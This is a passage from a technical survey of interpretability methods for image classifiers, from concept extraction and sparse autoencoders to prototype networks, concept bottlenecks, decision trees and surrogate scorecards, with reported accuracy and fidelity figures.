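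### From chosen concepts to extracted ones

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests only concepts that a person chooses, so it can't discover concepts that nobody thought of testing. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weight vector gives the direction in which activations become more "striped". TCAV then counts the zebra photographs for which a small step in this direction would raise the zebra logit.

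Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, describe two later methods that do not require a chosen concept. ACE (2019) cuts photographs of a class into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and scores each group with TCAV. CRAFT (2023) factorizes the activations and can also draw a heatmap for each concept on a single image. Fel (2024) argues in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes CRAFT, that all such methods have the same two stages. They first extract concepts by some form of dictionary learning, which expresses activations as weighted sums of a limited set of concepts. They then estimate each concept's importance, in effect by applying a heatmap method to concepts instead of pixels.

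For the class "husky" in ResNet-50, the procedure might go as follows.

1. Collect the activations. The user runs 60 images that the network labels "husky" and records one layer's output. A late layer has a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 1,024 activations at each, so the images give a matrix A with 11,760 rows and 1,024 columns.
2. Factorize them. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for two smaller matrices, U and V, with no negative entries, such that A ≈ UV. With six concepts, V has six rows, each a pattern of 1,024 activations. U records how much of each concept is present at each position.
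3. Rank the concepts. CRAFT varies the amounts of the concepts at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the output comes from each one.
4. Show examples. For each concept, the program displays the image crops in which it is strongest, and the user decides what they have in common.

If each position had only three activations, the patterns might be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A position with activations (2, 5, 3) would then contain two units of the first pattern and one of the second. Because no values are negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which makes each one more likely to correspond to a visible part. The factorization replaces 12 million activations with about 77,000 numbers, so it loses some information. The user also has to choose the layer and the number of concepts.

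The last step depends on human judgement, and crops can mislead. Herdt and Otero Baguer applied their own version of the procedure to a network that finds tumours in images of skin tissue. The crops for some concepts seemed to show whole islands of tumour. Synthetic images that they generated to activate the same concepts showed, more specifically, a row of cells along a tumour's edge, facing one particular direction.

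### Putting the explanation back into the network

If six concepts really explain a class, a network that receives only those concepts should predict the class. Herdt and Otero Baguer based a test on this idea. For each ImageNet class, they took up to 60 validation images that the network being explained assigned to the class, correctly or not, because leaving out the mistakes could hide the reasons for them.

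They put the ranking before the factorization. They used DeepLift, a heatmap method, with SmoothGrad to estimate how much each position in the layer contributed to the class's logit. They set positions with a negative contribution to zero and multiplied the others by their contribution, then factorized the result into six concepts. For each concept, they searched all 50,000 validation images for the crop whose activations were closest in direction to the concept. They then stacked the six crops into one image and gave it to the network.

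In a harder version of the test, the crops could come only from images that the network did not assign to the class. For "basketball", the network had labelled the six source images balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, but it labelled the stack of crops "basketball". The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 classes for which the test succeeded. The robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.

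| Network | Layer | Crops from any image | Crops only from images not predicted as the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Last convolutional | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Earlier | 56.3 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Last convolutional | 92.5 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-34 | Earlier | 34.3 | 20.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Last convolutional | 72.8 | 42.9 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Earlier | 22.0 | 14.0 |

The 71.0 per cent for ResNet-50 is impressive with 1,000 possible answers, and the average probability of the intended class was 0.619. The crops evidently contain much of what the network needs. But an image that the network doesn't label "basketball" may still contain a basketball, and some crops may simply isolate an object that was too small to determine the original label.

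The test also can't show that the network relies on the same six things in ordinary photographs, which never consist of six stacked strips. Herdt and Otero Baguer acknowledge that their method could equally be a way to generate adversarial examples, images designed to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The robust network's lower scores fit this interpretation.

Activations in the last convolutional layer predict the output better, which isn't surprising because they are close to it. But the crops there are 74 pixels square, compared with 32 at the earlier layer, and Herdt and Otero Baguer suspect that the concepts are harder to interpret. They advise against trusting the explanation of any class that fails the test. At the earlier layer of ResNet-50, 437 classes fail even the easier version.

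### Malamutes and huskies

The Alaskan malamute was one of the failures at the earlier layer of the robust ResNet-50. The malamute's six concepts were mostly a dog's nose, eyes and ears, and looked much like those for the Siberian husky. When the network received the stacked malamute crops, it gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37, "Siberian husky" 0.16 and "Alaskan malamute" only 0.14.

The procedure has the same weakness as a plain heatmap. It selected whatever raised the malamute logit most, even if that also raised the logits of other sled dogs. The malamute is not unusual, since 78 per cent of classes fail the easier test in this network at this layer.

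To contrast two classes, Herdt and Otero Baguer first collect the activations at positions that contribute strongly to each class, discarding any position below a quarter of the image's maximum. They then train a linear classifier to tell malamute positions from husky positions. For a position with activations x, the classifier computes a score z = w · x + b, which is positive on the malamute side. The method replaces x with

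x′ = max(z, 0) · x

This removes everything on the husky side and gives more weight to positions more distinctive of malamutes. The factorization and crop search then proceed as before. With the new crops, the malamute's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.50.

Only one of the new malamute concepts showed part of a dog's head. Others showed paws on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads. These other features don't distinguish a malamute from a husky, so the better explanation revealed a probable flaw in the network. To test this, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled "husky".

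| Image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person pasted in | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch of the same shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person raised the malamute's probability but adding the black patch did not, so covering part of the picture can't explain the change. However, the test used only one person, cut from a photograph that the network had labelled "malamute", and on average adding the person only made the two breeds equally probable.

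Contrasting every class with every other would take 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 linear classifiers, because malamute against husky and husky against malamute are separate explanations. In principle, half that number would be enough, since reversing the signs of w and b turns one classifier into the other, but each direction would still need its own factorization and crops. A user who wants to understand one confusion needs only one pair, which takes little computation.

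Herdt and Otero Baguer couldn't test all the pairs either. For each of the 1,000 starting classes, they picked ten target classes at random, and they repeated this five times. For each pair, they shifted the activations of the starting class's images along the classifier's direction and checked whether the network's prediction changed to the target. In the table, a change counts only if the target's average probability also reached the stated level.

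| Network | Pairs changed, probability at least 0.1 | Pairs changed, probability at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.3% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Tumour network (37 classes, all pairs) | 69.4% | 49.0% |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, shifting along the direction failed to change the prediction in about two thirds of cases, even with the best of ten shift sizes chosen for each pair. The robust network did best here but worst with the crops, so the two tests evidently measure different things. Most random pairs are of dissimilar classes, such as husky and flute, so the results don't show how well the method separates the similar classes that people would want to contrast.

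The tumour network also has to distinguish basal cell carcinoma from trichoblastoma, which look alike to doctors. The separate explanations of the two classes again looked the same, but the contrast between them highlighted the outer layer of skin and white gaps inside the tumour, both of which fit medical descriptions of the carcinoma. Masking the 20% of pixels most typical of trichoblastoma raised the average maximum probability of carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. The reverse experiment failed because masking carcinoma features lowered the probabilities of both diseases.

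### A summary of all 1,000 classes

Summit, a visualization system by Hohman and colleagues, is designed to explain every ImageNet class of one network, InceptionV1, using the network's own feature maps, or channels. For each image, Summit records the channels with the strongest peak activations in each layer, then counts how often each channel is recorded for each class. It also records which channels in one layer contribute most to each channel in the next. It then selects the most important channels and connections for a class with PageRank, an algorithm that search engines use to find important web pages. The resulting diagram runs from simple textures up to whole objects, with example crops for every channel.

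Producing all 1,000 diagrams took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. The diagram for the tench, a fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and none for a fish's eye or fin. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training data and found that most of the tench photographs show an angler holding up a catch. The diagram for the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage handling, has no people in it. The diagrams for black bears and brown bears share many channels in the middle layers and separate near the output, where they differ in fur and face colour.

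Summit counts how often a channel is active but doesn't measure its effect on the logit. Hohman and colleagues had to exclude five channels that counted as important for a great many classes but responded to irrelevant things such as the frame of the image. A channel that responds to hands in most tench photographs may well support the label "tench", but confirming this would require an experiment that removes the hands. Summit also displays one class at a time, so comparing the bear classes meant manually finding what their diagrams shared.

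### One dictionary for every class

A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many channels. Factorization addresses this by finding patterns across channels, but the methods above produce a separate set of patterns for each class. The "fur" vectors for husky and malamute may then differ slightly, which makes it hard to tell what the two classes share. Sparse autoencoders learn one large dictionary for all images, and became a popular tool for interpreting vision models in 2025 and 2026.

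Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the following form. Given the activation vector x of an image patch, the autoencoder computes a list of feature values f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (the sum of the entries of f)

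The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most feature values to zero, so only a few features describe each patch. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one concept. Stevens and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for a version of CLIP with 768 activations per patch.

An autoencoder also lets the user experiment on a concept. Stevens and colleagues selected the wing in a photograph that the model classified as a blue jay, and found a feature whose strongest examples all showed blue feathers. They lowered its value, reconstructed the activations, and added back whatever the original reconstruction had missed, so that only the chosen feature changed. The model's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is better evidence than a row of crops because it shows that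 the feature affects the prediction. But the researchers picked the examples by exploring the features by hand, and they don't report how often such an edit has the expected result.

With a shared dictionary, contrasting two classes could be simple. If the autoencoder works on the final representation h, and dⱼ is the direction of feature j, then that feature contributes

fⱼ · (wₐ − w_b) · dⱼ

to the difference between the logits of classes a and b. Nobody has to train a classifier for each pair. The formula leaves out the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it is only as useful as the features are understandable.

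Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that last point. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared autoencoder features with the bird attributes people had recorded for CUB. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the photographs showing it. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off.

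On CUB, every autoencoder matched the attributes much less well than linear classifiers trained directly on the same activations, so the autoencoders had recovered only part of the attribute information in those activations. Autoencoders with more features were not reliably better. In one popular design, TopK, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, and the largest they tried had 4,096 features. They also found that trained and untrained autoencoders scored similarly on a common measure of interpretability, which checks whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

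Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a language model to interpret autoencoder features. The model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations, guesses the concept, and then predicts the activations for other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder reconstructed its input well. The score had no strong correlation with any of the standard measures, most of which were also inconsistent with one another.

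Chiaburu and colleagues concede that a low score may partly reflect poor captions. Their check against human judgement was small, with 16 people and two features, "branches" and "water". The correlation between human and language model scores was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The paper also cites several others that found autoencoder features unstable.

### Labelled concepts and human limits

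Comparing features with labelled attributes assumes that the labels are a good standard. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that depend on such labels, including TCAV. These methods run the network on a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with concepts, and relate the network's behaviour to the labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. One neuron was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The two datasets also produced almost unrelated TCAV directions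 for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (identical directions would give 1), even though each direction detected its concept well in its own dataset. A user could get contradictory explanations of the same network by changing only the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing one that resembles the training data.

Methods that extract their own concepts don't need the labels, but the concepts still depend on the images used. Herdt and Otero Baguer extract the concepts for a class from at most 60 photographs, and different photographs might yield different concepts.

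Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet and a bathtub, those objects should be easier to detect than the bathroom itself. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the objects, parts and textures in a widely used probe collection, against 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For CUB, the medians were 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, higher than all five of its main concepts, which ranged from toilet (39.9) down to screen door (9.6).

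A network that can hardly detect screen doors probably doesn't identify bathrooms by them. The explanation more likely reflects that screen doors and bathrooms occur together. The CUB figures also matter for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the class, because these models use the same attributes. Klotz and colleagues use these attributes as their standard, so some of the poor matches they found may be due to the labels.

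Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Three groups marked which concepts were present in an image, then used explanations for four candidate classes to guess the network's prediction. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
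|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants took more time when explanations used more concepts, but their accuracy did not improve. Even explanations with eight concepts were barely better than plain examples. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 per cent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the upper limit is about 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use hundreds or more than a thousand.

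Six concepts for one pair of breeds are well within the limit. But the participants had only four classes to choose from, so the task was far easier than following a classifier with 1,000 classes.

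## Building or imitating classifiers in a readable form

Researchers use heatmaps and concept extraction to work out what a network has learned after training. The alternative is to constrain the network before training, so that people can read the steps between image and label. Rudin prefers this because such a model provides its own explanation, which is necessarily faithful to what the model computes. For photographs, the constraint usually covers only the last steps. A deep network still turns pixels into features, and people can read how the model gets from those features to a label.

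### Part prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors. A prototype is another vector of the same length. ProtoPNet finds the grid vector closest to the prototype and converts the squared distance d between them into a similarity score:

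s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head, corresponding to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of all the prototype scores.

Training first adjusts the features and prototypes together, with the output weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Extra terms in the loss pull each image's features towards a prototype of the right class and away from prototypes of other classes. The program then replaces every prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so each prototype can be shown as a real image patch. Finally, it refits the output weights with a penalty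 that pushes the weights to other classes towards zero. Without this penalty, the network could label a bird a sparrow mainly because it doesn't resemble anything else.

Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. ImageNet would need 10,000 at the same rate. At one minute each, inspecting them would take a person 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, whereas inspecting all pairs of classes would take four years. The number of prototypes grows only in proportion to the number of classes. Someone comparing husky with malamute needs to look at only 20 prototypes, provided each prototype's weights to other classes are close to zero.

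*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a binary tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the probability of taking the "present" branch is exp(−δ), where δ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction averages these probabilities across the leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf. After training, Nauta and colleagues prune uninformative leaves and can make every decision all-or-nothing without losing accuracy. For example, the tree then classifies a bird with a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager.

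A pruned tree for CUB has about 200 prototypes, and each photograph is compared with about eight of them. An ImageNet tree with a leaf for every class would need at least 999 prototypes, though a balanced tree would need only about ten decisions per photograph.

However, each prototype in such a tree is harder to interpret. Purity measures how consistently the patches that match a prototype show the same annotated body part. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports a purity of 0.46 for ProtoPNet on CUB's test photographs and only 0.14 for ProtoTree. A branching point that seems to test for a red throat may therefore respond to something else in many photographs. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a prototype from another network that matches both a bird's head and its wing, and presents a procedure that splits it in two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their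 purity from 0.84 to 0.90.

Janusz and colleagues' own method, ProtoQuant, scales to ImageNet. It leaves a trained network's features unchanged and learns a codebook, a list of prototypes shared by all classes. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of how strongly the prototypes appear in the image, with no negative weights. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten times as many prototypes as there are classes, but any class can use any prototype. On CUB, limiting each class to its ten most important prototypes lowered accuracy from 87.76 to 67.21 per cent, and further training brought it back to 86.07 per cent. Ten prototypes per class can therefore give nearly the same accuracy, but a model with high accuracy may still use more than ten per class, which leaves a reader more to inspect.

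### Matches that people cannot see

*This looks like what?* (2025) lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet readable: its output layer is linear, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties but not the third, because the network compares feature vectors rather than the pictures a reader sees.

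Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a ProtoPNet can give an absurd explanation for a correct label. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and added noise, too faint for people to see, to photographs the networks had classified correctly. With the right noise, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, while the label stayed correct.

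Noise like this rarely occurs by accident, so their other experiment is more worrying in practice. They saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. The prototypes of the compressed species then matched compressed test photographs strongly, but matched the uncompressed originals much less, even though the two versions look almost the same to people. The networks were using compression as evidence of species, and a reader can't tell this from seeing two similar wings side by side. Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and more varied training images make ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate.

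Even without hidden artefacts, a red wing may match a prototype because of its colour, shape or texture. LucidPPN, a later prototype network, makes the reason clearer by computing colour separately from shape and texture, but it is less accurate than the unconstrained network. Janusz and colleagues list their accuracies on CUB as 81.5 and 88.4 per cent respectively.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model classifies images using named concepts instead of image patches. One network gives each concept a score, such as 0.9 for "yellow belly", and a second stage, usually linear, computes the logits from these scores alone. If a user sees that a score is wrong, they can correct it and see whether the label changes.

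*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used 112 concepts for the 200 species in CUB, which gives a linear output layer 22,400 weights. At the same ratio, 1,000 classes would need 560 concepts and 560,000 weights. Comparing husky with malamute would involve only two rows of these weights, but each row would have 560 entries, far more than the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues found people would accept.

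On CUB, the six bottleneck models that Alshami and colleagues tested had accuracies of 70 to 74 per cent, against 73 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Five of them also predicted the concepts with at least 95 per cent accuracy. But a further test, on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species, suggests that the models often don't detect the concepts. They recognised the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases, which is below chance. They may be identifying the species first and then predicting its usual attributes, whereas the explanation presents the attributes as the basis for identifying the species.

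Heatmaps for the concepts also spread well beyond the right body parts. For every model on CUB, an average of at most 40 per cent of a Grad-CAM map's total fell on the annotated part. With Guided Grad-CAM the figure was 53 to 68 per cent, so it depends on the heatmap method.

### Concept scores that leak the label

A concept score can contain more information than whether the concept is present. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.84 may both mean "yes, the belly is yellow", while the output layer uses the difference to tell two species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male".

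Alshami and colleagues tested classifiers on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts. A classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every concept reached only about 12 per cent accuracy, because many classes have the same parts. Bottleneck models with continuous concept scores reached 71 to 75 per cent, close to ResNet-50's 77 per cent. Most of their accuracy must therefore come from information other than whether the parts are present.

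To measure leakage, Alshami and colleagues use concept-to-label leakage (CTL), which they take from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). For concept i, with predicted score cᵢ and true value cᵢ*, it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)) / H(y))

I(c, y) is the mutual information, or the number of bits that c reveals about the label y. H(y) is the entropy, or the uncertainty about the label in bits. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.64 bits. If 50 of them have yellow bellies, the true value of "yellow belly" reveals 0.81 bits. If the predicted score has four levels, each shared by a different group of 50 species, it reveals 2 bits, and the leakage is (2 − 0.81) / 7.64 = 0.16.

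*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs. It also measures inter-concept leakage, which is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. One design scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts, so a low score does not prove that the concepts explain the label.

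CTL also treats each concept separately, so it can miss information that only combinations of scores carry. The measure in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* avoids this by training one linear classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, then comparing how well they predict the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

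The most direct remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which predicts the label from concepts rounded to yes or no (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). In Alshami and colleagues' tests, hard bottlenecks leaked almost nothing. They reached 72 to 73 per cent accuracy on CUB, about the same as ResNet-50, but only 9 or 10 per cent on PartImageNet. Other designs also give the output layer an unrestricted representation of the image, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can reduce accuracy substantially. A hard bottleneck is a good choice when the concepts are rich enough to separate the classes, but somebody has to list and label those concepts.

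### Sums of local evidence

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, needs neither prototypes nor named concepts. It gives each small patch p of a photograph a score sₖ(p) for every class k, using nothing outside the patch, and averages the scores:

zₖ = the average of sₖ(p) over all patches p

The patch scores form a heatmap that accounts exactly for the whole logit. Subtracting the malamute's map from the husky's gives an equally exact contrast between the two classes. Nauta and colleagues quote BagNet's main finding that small image features are enough to classify ImageNet photographs, without any information about how those features are arranged.

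B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, extend the additive idea to the whole image. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x. A B-cos unit, whose weight vector w has length one, computes

(w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

With B = 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of its weighted sum, while one with a cosine of 0.3 keeps 30 per cent. Training therefore favours weights that line up with patterns in the images. For any one image, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of pixel values, whose terms form the heatmap. But the weights in that sum change with the image, so the heatmap doesn't predict what would happen if someone edited the image.

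Both designs produce faithful heatmaps, but the maps don't show what the network detected in a region. An ImageNet classifier would also produce 1,000 maps for every photograph, with no summary of any class. In practice, a reader would pick two or three competing classes and subtract one map from another.

### Decision trees over network features

Neural-backed decision trees keep the feature network and reorganise only the output layer. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) takes the class weight vectors wₖ of a trained network and repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups until they form one tree. Each branching point gets the average weight vector of the classes below it. To classify an image, the tree takes the dot product of the representation h with the vectors of the two branches at each branching point, then applies a softmax to get the probability of each branch. The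 probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path.

Suppose, as before, that the logits are 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 1 for flute, and ignore the constants bₖ. The dog branch's score is the average of 5 and 4, or 4.5, so the tree gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 against "flute". Within the dog branch, it gives husky a probability of 0.73 against malamute. The husky's overall probability is 0.97 × 0.73 = 0.71, almost the same as in the ordinary softmax. Wan and colleagues also train the network further with a loss based on these path probabilities, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to separate groups of classes.

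For ImageNet, the tree has 999 branching points. Wan and colleagues automatically name each one with the most specific term in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, that covers all the classes below it. This works for "dog" but fails when the classes share an attribute or a setting. For example, pencil and wire are both cylindrical, and fish and boat are both found in water. A person then has to guess what the group means from its members.

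The tree can show that the network's confidence was high for "dog" but low for the breed, which helps locate a mistake. It doesn't explain the choice of breed. If husky and malamute are neighbours in the tree, their branching point compares the same two logits as the original network, and the features behind those logits are no more readable than before.

### The cost in accuracy

The table compares readable classifiers with unconstrained networks that have the same feature network. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

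| Design | Feature network | Dataset | Readable | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | CUB, cropped | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | CUB | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Hard concept bottleneck | ResNet-50 | CUB | 73 | 73 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9 | 84.1 |
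| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Neural-backed tree | EfficientNet | ImageNet | 76.6 | 77.2 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. ResNet-50's accuracy on CUB is 73 per cent in one study and 84.5 per cent in another, presumably because the researchers trained it differently. Within each row, the loss of accuracy is never much more than three percentage points.

That loss is small, but few of the designs have been tested on ImageNet. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, looked for public ImageNet versions of ProtoPNet and three of its successors and found none. InfoDisent, another prototype method, reaches 67.8 per cent accuracy with ResNet-50, 13 points below the unconstrained network.

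### Must a readable model exist?

Rudin argues that accuracy and readability don't have to conflict. The best evidence for this comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. For images, Rudin cites ProtoPNet, which she co-authored.

Rudin also uses the Rashomon set to give a general reason to expect readable models. If the set is large and its models make diverse predictions, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them well, and some of those functions probably belong to the set themselves. A large Rashomon set therefore often contains a readable model, though Rudin adds that it may be hard to find.

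The size of the set proves little by itself. Reordering the 100 neurons of one layer, along with their weights, gives more than 10¹⁵⁷ networks that all compute the same function, and none is easier to read than the others. Rudin requires the predictions to be diverse, which rules out this example. But networks can disagree about thousands of difficult photographs even if none of them is close to a simple function. Rudin's argument therefore makes it plausible that a readable model exists, but doesn't prove it.

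Whether the Rashomon set contains a readable classifier also depends on the required form and the chosen margin. On PartImageNet, no classifier that relies on correct yes-or-no answers about the 40 concepts can come near ResNet-50's accuracy, however many good networks there are. On CUB, ProtoQuant with ten prototypes per class is 2.3 points below the unconstrained ConvNeXt-Tiny, so it belongs to the Rashomon set at a margin of three points but not one. The ImageNet results show that networks with a readable last stage can come within a point of the original, but not that the features feeding that stage could be readable too.

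Finding a readable model is a separate problem. The algorithm that produced the three rules can prove that no other list of rules gives a better balance of accuracy and length. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, so if a readable ImageNet classifier stops improving at 70 per cent accuracy, its designers can't tell whether the form is too restrictive or the training failed. With 1,000 classes, Rudin's argument is a good reason to try a readable design before settling for a black box. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require little more than that, since organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

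### Scorecards that imitate a trained network

When people already depend on a particular network (the teacher), they can train a readable model (the surrogate) to imitate it. Fidelity measures how often the two give the same answer. Rudin objects that if a surrogate is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't know when to trust it. A surrogate can also agree with its teacher while using different features, as the race-based rule does in Rudin's re-arrest example.

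AtomEx, by Tredowicz and colleagues, imitates a vision transformer's decisions about one ImageNet class at a time. It runs the transformer on sixteen slightly shifted copies of a photograph to obtain a 56-by-56 grid of feature vectors. It assigns each grid position to the most similar of 20 learned prototypes, which divides the photograph into groups of positions. Ten of the groups can count as evidence, and the other ten absorb irrelevant regions. A small network learns to predict the transformer's decision from the maps of the first ten groups alone, while a penalty on long boundaries keeps the groups compact. AtomEx then replaces the small network with a scorecard. Each group earns a whole number of points if it covers more than a set share of the image, and the scorecard accepts the image if the total is high enough.

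The card for "beagle" requires 6 points. Tredowicz and colleagues named the groups after looking at them.

| Group | Share needed | Points | Share in a beagle photograph | Share in a photograph of a black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 4.66% | 10.84% |
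| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| **Total points** | | | **11** | **4** |

The beagle passes even though its muzzle group is too small to count. The black dog earns points only for its ears and back.

Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the cards had a fidelity of 98.4 per cent, with equal weight given to images the teacher accepts and images it rejects. Of the 60 cards, 58 used only four to six groups. But most of the rejected images were easy to reject because they came from all over ImageNet. Among images from the five classes most similar to the target, the cards rejected only 62 per cent of those the teacher rejected. The beagle cards rejected 16 per cent, and a version that also subtracts points for contrary evidence raised this only to 31 per cent. The cards therefore explain what distinguishes a beagle from a bus much better than what distinguishes it from another hound.

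Fidelity also dropped sharply when Tredowicz and colleagues edited the photographs by replacing the pixels of a group with pixels from another image. When this changed the teacher's answer, the small network's answer also changed in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases, and the cards did little better. A card can therefore predict the teacher's answers to ordinary photographs without showing what those answers depend on. People also found the cards hard to apply. After studying them, participants correctly predicted the teacher's yes-or-no answer for 60.4 per cent of new photographs.

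A full set of ImageNet cards would contain about 5,000 groups, and each card would have its own vocabulary. Together, the cards would not form a single classifier, because each gives a separate yes or no and several could accept the same photograph. Tredowicz and colleagues have tested cards for 23 classes.

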